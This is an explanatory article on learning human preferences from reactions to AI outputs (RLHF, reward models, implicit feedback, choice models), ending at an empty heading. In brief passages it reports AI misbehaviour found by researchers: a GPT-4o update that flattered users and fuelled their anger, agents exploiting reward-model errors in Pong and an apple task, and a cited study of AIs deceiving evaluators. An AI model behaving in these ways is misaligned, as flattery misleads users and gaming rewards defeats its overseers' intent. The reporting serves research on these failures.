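# Inferring human preferences from reactions to AI outputs, and whether the inference holds in open-ended use

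## What it means to infer preferences from reactions

An AI system can learn what people want by producing something, recording how people react to it, and working out a goal that would explain the reactions. It then acts on that goal. Researchers usually call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and developers such as OpenAI and Meta use it in training their chat assistants. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. A programmer ordinarily writes the rule that sets the reward, but in RLHF the rule comes from people's reactions.

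*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, shows the method at its simplest. The researchers taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips without giving the learning algorithm a formula for a backflip. Instead, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot moving and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

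The researchers made the backflip comparisons themselves and knew exactly what the algorithm needed, so the backflip alone is weak evidence that other people can teach this way. The paper also covers standard robot tasks that come with a scoring rule, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to check the results. Contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm made the comparisons for most of these tasks. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the real scoring rule.

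### The four steps

The experiment ran as a loop with four steps: show, record, fit, act.

Hopper began by moving at random, and the software showed the person clips of the movement. A *trial output* is anything a system produces and shows to a person in order to learn from the response, such as a clip, a written answer or a ranking. A *reaction* is anything the person does in response that the system records. Here the reactions were choices between two clips. The person could also call a tie or decline to compare the clips, and pairs they declined to compare were dropped from the data.

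To fit a model to the recorded choices, the researchers assumed that each clip had a hidden score and that a person was more likely to pick the clip with the higher score. They then trained a neural network until its scores predicted the choices as well as possible. The resulting scoring rule is the *learned target*, and the network that stores it is the *reward model* (mostly called the "reward predictor" in the 2017 publications).

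A separate network, the *policy*, controlled the robot's movements. Reinforcement learning adjusted the policy towards movements that the reward model scored highly. Those movements supplied new clips, and the process repeated. To save the person's time, the software trained several reward models and showed the person the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most.

In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) stress that this design separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. This separation makes the method practical by limiting how much a person has to judge. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy needed about 70 hours of simulated movement to learn the backflip. The 900 pairs of clips amount to at most an hour of footage, so the person judged roughly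 one per cent of what the robot did, and the reward model scored the rest. The policy therefore learned to satisfy a prediction of the person's choices, which can differ from the choices the person would have made.

### Recognising a good result

The more familiar way to give such a system a goal is to write the goal down. OpenAI tried this for the backflip too, and after two hours of work arrived at the following rule:

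reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Here *backroll* is the speed of backward rotation, *height* is the height of the robot's body, *vel_act* is larger when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already turning, and *backslide* is backward speed. The rule does produce a flip. OpenAI judged it much less elegant than the flip learned from human choices, but OpenAI made both, so the judgment isn't independent.

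The backflip formula rewards spin above all and has no term for landing upright. Somebody had to guess which measurable quantities make up a backflip and how to weight them. For many tasks, nobody knows where to begin guessing. Christiano and colleagues mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the formula would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings. A rough approximation is easy to write, but a system can score well on it without doing what anyone wanted.

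People can also teach a system by doing the task themselves. The system may copy their actions (imitation learning) or infer the goal behind them (inverse reinforcement learning). Both approaches need someone who can perform the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and very nonhuman shapes, which people find hard to control. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already made this argument using a simulated helicopter. A novice who cannot fly it can still give feedback if they can judge how well it flies.

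*Deep TAMER* (2017), which extends Knox and Stone's method to deep neural networks, includes a small direct test of this. Nine people each played two games of Bowling, a video game, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for fifteen. Every agent matched or exceeded the trainers' average score. The evidence is limited to nine people and one simple game, but it suggests that people's judgement can produce better play than their own.

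A person who reacts to outputs only has to recognise a good result, not produce one. However, OpenAI warned in its 2017 announcement that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what correct behaviour looks like.

### A short history

Knox and Stone's system of 2009 was called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Trainers watched an agent play Tetris and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent fitted a model of the trainer's approval and made whichever move the model scored highest. It looked no further ahead than that, on the reasoning that an attentive trainer has already weighed the long-term effects of a move before pressing a key. (The 2017 system differs here, since its policy maximises a sum of predicted rewards over time.)

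Nine people trained Tetris agents, and at least a quarter of them could not program. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone tried for comparison cleared roughly 30 after hundreds of games. Other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent play any better. It is unclear from the results whether the trainers' judgement or the very simple model of their approval limited the agents' performance.

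The 2017 work extended the idea to deep neural networks and to harder tasks, including Atari games. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Dario Amodei, a co-author, described the results as limited to very simple environments. He also suggested that the method might prove useful in other areas, including writing and technical support.

Within a few years, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the loop to writing, using summaries of posts from Reddit, a discussion site. They collected 64,832 comparisons from paid labelers, whom they trained and monitored closely because labelers in earlier work had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. People preferred summaries from a model trained on such choices, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural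 network), to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then moved from one task to many. The requests came largely from customers of OpenAI's language models, who asked for stories, ideas, rewrites and answers to questions. A team of 40 contracted labelers first wrote examples of good answers and later ranked the model's answers. Training on both produced InstructGPT. Labelers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger that had no such training. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any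 broader notion of "human values".

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. They trained a reward model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji from a user, as about one message in a thousand does. When they gave this prediction the largest weight they tried, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

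In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It told people what they liked to hear, even validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. Its early assessment was that the clicks and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had until then held sycophancy in check.

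Ordinary users have not fully replaced hired judges since then. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chat characters that Meta built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger specifically to increase engagement. That goal makes user behaviour an especially natural training signal, but the team kept trained annotators' comparisons as its primary signal because the behavioural data remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The team tried five user signals and ended up relying on two, whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs-up, and it used those only to select training examples.

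Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding agent on the responses of real users and reports producing a new version of the model every five hours. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied such continual updating over longer periods, using simulated users and small language models that retrained every night for up to a year. Learning from the users' reactions kept working only when a filter excluded failed attempts from the training data and the user could see whether the task had succeeded.

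### From tested outputs to new ones

Every system in this history learns a target from people's reactions to some outputs and applies it to others. The *tested range* is the kinds of request and output that people reacted to. Sometimes the target also works well outside this range. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarising model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, and its summaries of news articles were nearly as good as the reference summaries, even though it had no training on news.

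The target can also fail, as it did when Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training and let the policy keep learning without new ones. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, and that kept the same rally going endlessly. Leike and colleagues explain that as the agent explored, the reward model had to estimate rewards for situations on which it had received no feedback, and it could overestimate them. The policy then learned to seek out those situations.

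A close fit to the recorded reactions is not enough to tell which of these outcomes to expect. The question is how far a target inferred from reactions still reflects what people want when a system acts outside the range of cases they reacted to. *Narrow use* means use on a bounded kind of task, close to that range. *Open-ended use* means use on whatever people ask, including tasks, plans and consequences that nobody has reacted to.

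Deployed products range between narrow and open-ended use. Cursor's code-completion model is near the narrow end. It suggests code, the programmer accepts it or does not, and the next case is much like the last. After training on such reactions, a new version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. ChatGPT is near the open end, and its uses change after deployment. In its account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year before.

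## What people are shown and how their reactions are recorded

The choice of which outputs to show people and which of their responses to record sets the tested range before anyone fits a reward model. The model has to extrapolate to anything outside that range.

### Where trial outputs come from

The samples people react to usually come from the current policy, which is whatever training has so far taught the system to do. The Hopper clips came from the policy, and so did the answers that labelers ranked for InstructGPT. People therefore judge what the system actually does, and the samples change as the policy changes, which matters once selection pressure builds up. But people never see behavior the policy doesn't produce. If a robot always takes the same safe road, the clips show only that road, and the reward model learns nothing about the ditch beside it.

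Choosing clips on which several reward models disagree, as in the backflip experiment, helps because the person's answer is likely to change the models' scores. But disagreement is a rough guide, because networks trained on the same few examples can all make the same mistake. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* that uncertainty estimates are inaccurate early in training.

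A company with a product can also test outputs on its users. In an A/B test, the company gives two groups of users different versions of the system and compares what the groups do. Social media platforms test ranking algorithms this way to find the ones that keep users coming back, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Live tests reach the people the product is for, in the situations where they use it, but bad outputs can harm those people.

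### Behaviour that never happened

Some outputs are too dangerous to try. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of driving a robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. If people can react only to what a system has done, the system must do these things before it can learn that people object.

Reddy and colleagues avoided this by having the user judge imaginary behaviour. In their method, ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), the researchers first train a simulator on recordings of behaviour, which can come from random movement or from safe demonstrations. The simulator predicts how an episode may start and what each action leads to. Second, the software searches for imaginary sequences of behaviour worth asking about, and the user labels each moment in them as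 good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and the search repeats with the updated model until the user is satisfied with its predictions. Third, once the user is satisfied, an agent acts in the real environment, using the simulator to plan for high predicted reward.

The search covers four kinds of sequence:

- sequences on which several reward models disagree as much as possible;
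- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which bring up behaviour that the model wrongly scores as good;
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger that ordinary behaviour rarely contains;
- sequences as different as possible from anything the user has already labelled.

In each case the software looks for the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) is the quantity the search targets, such as the amount of disagreement, p(τ) is how likely the sequence is under the simulator, and λ sets the weight given to realism. If λ is zero, the search can produce scenes that could never occur.

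The clearest test used a small square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. In training, the agent started at the lower left and reached the goal without encountering the trap. In the test, it started at the upper right, with the trap in its way. The "user" was a program that labelled positions by the true rule. Reward models that learned only from behaviour in the training environment had no information about the trap, and their agents got caught in it 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. It reached the goal roughly 60 to 80% of the time, according to Leike and Reddy's chart.

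ReQueST also removed an error from the reward model before any agent could act on it. In the first examples, neutral positions were at the lower left and good ones were a little further up and to the right, so the reward model extrapolated that the far upper right would be better still. The search for high predicted reward then produced imaginary visits to that corner, and the simulated user corrected the error by labelling them neutral.

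Reddy and colleagues laid out this map so that ordinary sampling would miss the trap, and they wrote its simulator by hand, so the size of the margin is no guide to other tasks. They also ran the test with the agent starting in the same place as in training. ReQueST then did about as well as ordinary sampling, or worse, and the same happened in a task of classifying handwritten digits. Imaginary cases helped with situations that the policy had not met. For familiar situations, the user's time was better spent on real behaviour. (In a car-racing game, ReQueST came out ahead even with identical starting conditions, because the other methods asked about too narrow a range of driving and seldom about leaving the road.)

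Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated users with people. Their agent collected apples in a three-dimensional arena and could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. A single contractor in each of two rounds judged the imagined behaviour, which took only ten hours in total. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, and the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining unsafe events were contractors falling off the edge while exploring.

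The contractors drew a curve for each clip, between −1 and 1, to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. They were told to base the curve on the distance to the nearest apple. Because the curves didn't record eating, which was the whole task, an agent that maximised them would walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 for an apple that disappeared at close range.

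### Comparisons, ratings and thumbs

Comparisons are the most deliberate kind of reaction. They come mostly from paid judges, and the cost depends on how long the outputs take to compare. The backflip clips took at most four seconds a pair. Summaries and chat answers take longer because the judges have to read them. A comparison records which output a person prefers but not whether either was good, so one of two wrong answers is still recorded as the better one. A reward model that learns from comparisons can therefore rank the answers to one request well and still give scores that mean little when compared across requests.

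A rating gives a number to a single output, so ratings can record that every output shown was bad. Someone must first decide what the number measures. HelpSteer, a public dataset of about 37,000 rated answers, has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the helpfulness score as its measure of preference. The rater can also be a model, as in UltraFeedback, another dataset the paper uses, where GPT-4 gave the scores.

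Users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with one click, but the click doesn't record their reason. They may click thumbs-up because an answer was right or because it was flattering, a weakness that GPT-4o's withdrawn update exposed. Few people click, and hearts, for example, were rare on Meta's chatbot. Developers could ask for more explicit reactions, but Wang and colleagues point out that this interrupts users.

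### Follow-up messages

People who never click a rating button sometimes evaluate an answer in their next message. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from such messages in WildChat, a large public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted an initial sample of 10,000 follow-up messages by their attitude to the previous answer. About 82% expressed no view, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Users complain when something is wrong but otherwise mostly move on. In a check by hand, 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the last answer.

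For the full dataset, the same language model assigned each follow-up to one of five levels of satisfaction:

1. Explicit rejection: the user criticises the answer or shows frustration.
2. Error correction: the user points out a mistake or a missed instruction.
3. Neutral ambiguity: the user gives no clear sign either way.
4. Positive engagement: the user builds on the answer with evident interest.
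5. Explicit satisfaction: the user gives thanks or reports that the problem is solved.

Most messages are unclear, so much depends on how the labeller treats them. Peng and colleagues describe a conservative rule in which the labeller chooses neutral unless there is strong evidence. Their prompt is looser, because it allows the labeller to assess the chatbot's answer for itself when a message is unclear. The labeller then moves the case up to positive engagement if the answer is correct and helpful, or down to explicit rejection if it is misleading, wrong or unsafe. Someone who wrote only "Okay, next question" can therefore be recorded as pleased or angry because of a language model's opinion of the answer.

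The researchers then made two corrections. In one, they relabelled neutral cases as positive if the user had sent a similar request within two turns and been pleased with the result. This added about 12,310 positive cases, an increase of 29%. The evidence for this step is a check of 20 cases, 90% of which supported it. After both corrections, they discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 labelled answers.

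By these figures, positive cases make up close to 30% of the finished dataset, compared with about 6% of the messages that expressed any view in the first sample. The step just described accounts for under a quarter of the positives, so most of the difference presumably comes from the broader definition of a positive reaction and from the labeller's assessments. The dataset keeps only the final label, which doesn't show whether the judgment was the user's or the labeller's.

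The other correction dealt with refusals. Users often complain when a chatbot declines a dangerous request, even though declining was right. The labeller found and corrected the labels for only about 572 such complaints, or three in every thousand labels. In tests on sensitive requests, a version of the reward model with 4 billion parameters rated the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with the correction, compared with 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, however, the correction reduced how often the model rated the helpful answer higher, from 97% of cases to 72%.

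Peng and colleagues compared the resulting model, WildReward, with eight reward models trained in the usual way, on pairs of answers in which one answer is marked as better. The figures are percentages of correct choices on standard tests.

| Test | WildReward (8 billion parameters) | Best pair-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
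| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads on two tests, one of resistance to attractive style and one of factual correctness. It does less well at predicting which answer people prefer, which is odd for a model built on people's reactions. Peng and colleagues attribute the lead to real users complaining about answers that are long and wrong. The lead could also come from the labeller, which was allowed to grade answers on correctness when the user was unclear, or from WildReward's base model, Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and InternLM2 models behind its rivals. The comparison shows that follow-up messages can yield a competitive reward model, but it cannot separate the effect of the messages from these other differences.

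A second experiment is easier to interpret because only the number of users varied. Reward models trained on the same amount of data did better when the messages came from ten times as many users. Small panels of paid labelers, such as InstructGPT's, cannot supply that variety.

WildReward also gave more consistent scores across different requests. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 real cases by checking whether answers that had pleased users scored higher than answers that had not. The same labelling process produced the test cases, which favours WildReward. Two of the researchers had first removed complaints that reflected personal preference, treating them as noise, and kept those about objectively poor answers. This is sensible for measuring quality, but it discards part of the evidence about what people want.

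Reacting in a follow-up message takes users no extra effort, since they would have written the message anyway. But these reactions leave out everyone who gives up and closes the window, and they can mislead when someone politely thanks the system for work that failed.

### Facial expressions

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to learn from reactions that people don't intend as teaching, such as a scowl at a robot vacuum that gets stuck. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay rose and fell with the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told them that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but didn't mention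 teaching.

Six of the researchers first watched the recordings with the objects on the grid disguised and ranked the three events by the viewers' faces. Five did better than chance, but only one did so by a statistically reliable margin. A neural network trained on the recordings also beat chance on episodes left out of its training. In a live trial with ten new viewers, the taxi revised its estimate of the rewards from their faces as it drove. It earned more than random driving would have in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven, the rewards it rated most likely at the end were ones that lead to the best behaviour.

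Cui and colleagues then applied the network to a different task, in which a robot arm sorted cans for recycling. The network used viewers' faces to rank eight recordings of the robot by how well the task had gone. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. There were only eight recordings, and the network had already been trained on the same viewers' faces, but this is some evidence that a network trained to interpret faces during one task can also do so during another.

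Facial expressions take no effort from the viewer, but they are the hardest reaction to interpret. A smile can mean satisfaction or frustration, and it may come before the event it relates to or some time after. The viewers in the experiment sat in an isolated room and watched the screen, whereas a person at home may be reacting to something else, such as their phone. The researchers also used payment to set what the viewers wanted, so they knew what each expression should mean. They did not test preferences that people already had. Cui and colleagues also warn about consent, since the same technique could record how people respond to advertisements or political messages without their knowledge.

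### What silence means

A company can log when users copy or share an answer, without asking them for feedback. When users do neither, the company can't tell whether they found the answer useless or enjoyed it. Wang and colleagues add that some answers draw reactions more readily than others. People copy good factual answers into their notes, but hardly anyone copies a line of friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

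They treat a copy as the product of two yes-or-no quantities:

Y = Y\* × T

Y\* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to react. Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, which happens only if Y\* and T are both 1.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 factual answers and 100 conversational ones. Users like 50 of the factual answers and copy 40 of those. They like 80 of the conversational answers and copy 8 of those.

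| | Factual | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 40 | 8 |
| Liked, not copied | 10 | 72 |
| Disliked, not copied | 50 | 20 |

The logs contain only the top row. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as disliked will score the factual answers five times as high, although users liked the conversational ones more. A policy trained on those scores would learn to produce answers that people copy.

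Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains two estimators side by side. One estimates the chance *p* that the user likes an answer, and the other the chance *t* that the user is disposed to react. An answer that someone copied counts as liked. An uncopied answer counts as partly liked, with a weight of

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Each uncopied factual answer gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.17, and each uncopied conversational answer gets 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.92, or about 0.78. The 60 uncopied factual answers therefore count as 10 likes, which brings the total to the correct 50 when added to the 40 copied ones. The 92 uncopied conversational answers count as 72 likes, and the 8 copied ones bring that total to the correct 80. In practice, *p* and *t* start out as guesses, and the software recalculates the weights as training improves those guesses.

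Wang and colleagues prove that the correction removes the bias if the estimated weights are right. This condition is hard to meet because only the product of *p* and *t* can be estimated from the logs. For example, the copy rate would be 8% if users liked 80% of the answers and were disposed to copy 10%, but also if they liked 10% and were disposed to copy 80%. Distinguishing these cases requires something besides the copy data, such as an assumption about which features of an answer affect liking and which affect copying.

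To measure the gain, Wang and colleagues took three public datasets with known ratings, sorted the answers into liked and disliked, and simulated which ones drew a reaction. They scored each method by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best earlier correction | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
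| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmful answers) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting for silence in some way, and ImplicitRM adds a little more. Both of its parts contribute. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² fell from 0.79 to 0.68 when the researchers removed its allowance for silent users who were pleased, and to 0.65 when they stopped it from learning how readily each answer draws a reaction. The benefit was largest where reactions were scarce. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM led the uncorrected method by 0.10 when nine in ten liked answers drew a reaction and by about 0.65 when one in ten did, and hearts on Meta's chatbot are far scarcer than that.

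The tests used simulated reactions rather than real users' clicks. The chance of a reaction depended on whether the answer was truly good, not on whether it was factual or conversational, so the tests do not reproduce the imbalance in the example above. The method's correction also uses only the request and the answer, so if some people react more than others, their tastes still count for more in the learned target.

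### Continued use

The least deliberate reaction is continuing to use the product. Every user supplies this signal, and it costs nothing to collect. Meta used it for its chat characters, and social media feeds have relied on similar signals for longer. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten types of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes. Randomised experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with this algorithm than with a plain list of the latest tweets from accounts they followed, which implies that they preferred the algorithm if time spent is the measure.

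In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed them both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, participants reported what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about the tweet's slant and its hostility to the other side.

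The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from their average). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, readers felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Readers did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

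Readers reported feeling more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety after reading the algorithm's tweets. The researchers had expected more happiness but less of the other three, because platforms tune their algorithms to bring people back and pleasant feelings should help with that.

Participants had largely chosen the accounts that both timelines drew on, so they might have liked angry tweets and merely lacked a way to ask for them. Milli and colleagues therefore ran an exploratory analysis, building a third timeline from the tweets they had already collected, ranked by how much each participant said they valued them. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, so the same people's engagement and survey answers pointed to different preferences.

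The survey answers are not necessarily more accurate. People may describe the reader they would like to be, and the participants were crowd workers willing to install a browser extension. The timeline built from their answers also tilted towards tweets that agreed with the reader's existing politics, which may be a fault.

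## Turning reactions into a learned target

To turn a record of clicks and comparisons into scores, developers assume a rule, called the *choice model*, that links what people want to how they react. The same record gives different learned targets under different choice models, and more data does not correct a wrong choice model.

### The standard choice model

The usual choice model for comparisons gives each output a hidden score and makes the output with the higher score more likely to win, though not certain to. If A scores s(A) and B scores s(B), a person prefers A to B with probability

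P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [s(A) − s(B)]))

This is the logistic function applied to β times the difference in scores. It equals 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises further above the other's. β is positive, and the higher it is, the more consistently the person picks the output they value more. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, and as Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, it is now the basis for training reward models.

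Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, and that β is 1. Inverting the formula shows that the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of A beating B are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, which has a logarithm of about 1. The odds of B beating C are 88 to 12, or about 7.3, which has a logarithm of about 2. Only the gaps matter, so C can have a score of 0, which puts B at 2 and A at 3. The gap between A and C is therefore 3, so the model predicts that A would beat C about 95% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

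Comparing A with C therefore tests the model. If people pick A only 70% of the time, no three scores can reproduce all three percentages, and the best fit only approximates them. Preferences can also run in a circle, which Lambert says happens when the things people compare are complex. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although people have a clear preference in each.

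### Fitting a reward model

A person can score three answers by hand, but a reward model has to score any answer to any request, so its scores come from a neural network that reads the text. For each comparison in the data, the training software uses the network's current scores to compute the probability of the judge's actual choice. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of this probability. A choice given a probability of 95% adds 0.05 to the total loss, and one given 5% adds 3.0. Training adjusts the network to minimize this total.

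Each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that the network had given to the opposite choice, so a choice it had rated 5% likely has 19 times the effect of one it had rated 95% likely. The same adjustment also changes the scores of other answers with similar features, which lets a reward model score answers that nobody has compared but also means that one misleading comparison can affect many answers. For film clips of a robot, the network scores each moment, and the clip's score is the sum.

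Large gaps between scores are hard to measure. If A wins 97 of 100 comparisons, the gap is about 3.5, and if it wins 99, the gap is about 4.6. Those two extra wins add as much as the whole gap between A and B in the example above. If A wins every time, no finite gap is large enough, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) avoids this problem in its mathematical analysis by adding a small penalty for large scores. The gap then depends partly on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to people's preferences.

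Judges can also rate how much better one answer is than another. Those comparing answers for Anthropic's early Claude models, for example, used an eight-point scale. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. "Much better" then counts the same as "slightly better", and the reward model has to infer the strength of a preference from how often people choose the same way.

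A thumbs-up concerns a single answer, so there is no second score to subtract. One simple approach is to compare the answer's score with a threshold, t:

P(thumbs-up for A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(A) − t]))

An answer that gets a thumbs-up from 88% of the people who click is then 2 points above the threshold. But people have different thresholds. In a comparison, a judge's generosity cancels out because it applies to both answers. Thumbs ratings lack this correction, so an answer can score well because it happened to reach generous users.

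For training on such labels, Lambert points to Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2024. KTO works with single labelled answers, so developers do not have to collect pairs. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people value an outcome relative to a reference point. The threshold here plays a similar role. Lambert adds that alternatives to pairs are still not widely used.

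### Other reactions as choices

Researchers have also inferred people's goals from demonstrations, and from people pushing a robot away or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all of these as choices people make, often implicitly, in line with what they want. For example, switching off a robot is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. The logistic rule extends to any number of options, where each option's probability is proportional to exp(β × its score).

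To apply this to a new kind of reaction, a developer has to decide what the person could have done instead and what each option implies about the outcome. These decisions are easy for a comparison, because the software showed both options, but harder for continued use. For example, an employee who opens the only chatbot their company allows has not chosen it over a rival. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong list of options can have catastrophic effects on the inferred goal. Wang and colleagues' correction for silent users deals with a similar problem, since silence need not mean rejection.

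### What ideal comparisons would reveal

Under ideal conditions, a system can learn everything it needs to know about people's preferences from their comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people follow the logistic model exactly, see everything the system does, and compare every possible course of behaviour with every other as often as necessary. Their choices then determine the total value of each course, up to a constant shared by all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this result to study people who see only part of the behaviour.

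Each difference in value corresponds to a different probability, so the exact probability gives the exact difference. If one course's value is set to zero, its comparisons with the others give all their values. The true value of that reference course remains unknown, but adding 10 to every course's value doesn't change which course is best. Nor does it change which policy is best when outcomes involve chance, because every policy's average rises by the same 10.

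The result concerns total rewards, and the rewards for individual moments can still vary. For example, one reward rule might give a delivery robot 10 points on arrival. Another might do the same but also give it 5 points for entering the last street and take them back when it leaves that street, whether by arriving or by turning away. Every complete trip has the same total under both rules, so comparisons of complete trips cannot distinguish them. The best behaviour is also the same, so the difference doesn't matter in that environment. Comparisons provide no information about events that cannot happen in the environment, which matters if someone later uses the reward model elsewhere.

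This result depends on people choosing inconsistently. If someone who prefers A to B and B to C always chose accordingly, their choices would reveal the order of the three but not the distances between them. The distances matter when a system has to take risks. If A scores 3 and C scores 0, an even chance of either is worth 1.5 on average, so B is better than the gamble if it scores 2 and worse if it scores 1. Under the logistic model, people depart from their usual choice more often when the options are close in value, so the frequency of these departures reveals the distances.

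Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the inconsistency. Many other kinds of error do not reveal how strong a preference is. Someone may choose inconsistently because they are tired or the text is hard to follow, and this will show up in the fitted scores as a weak preference. Lang and colleagues use the same model but say it is false in practice. They call it an optimistic assumption and expect real problems to be at least as bad as those in their analysis.

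### Consistency and strength of preference

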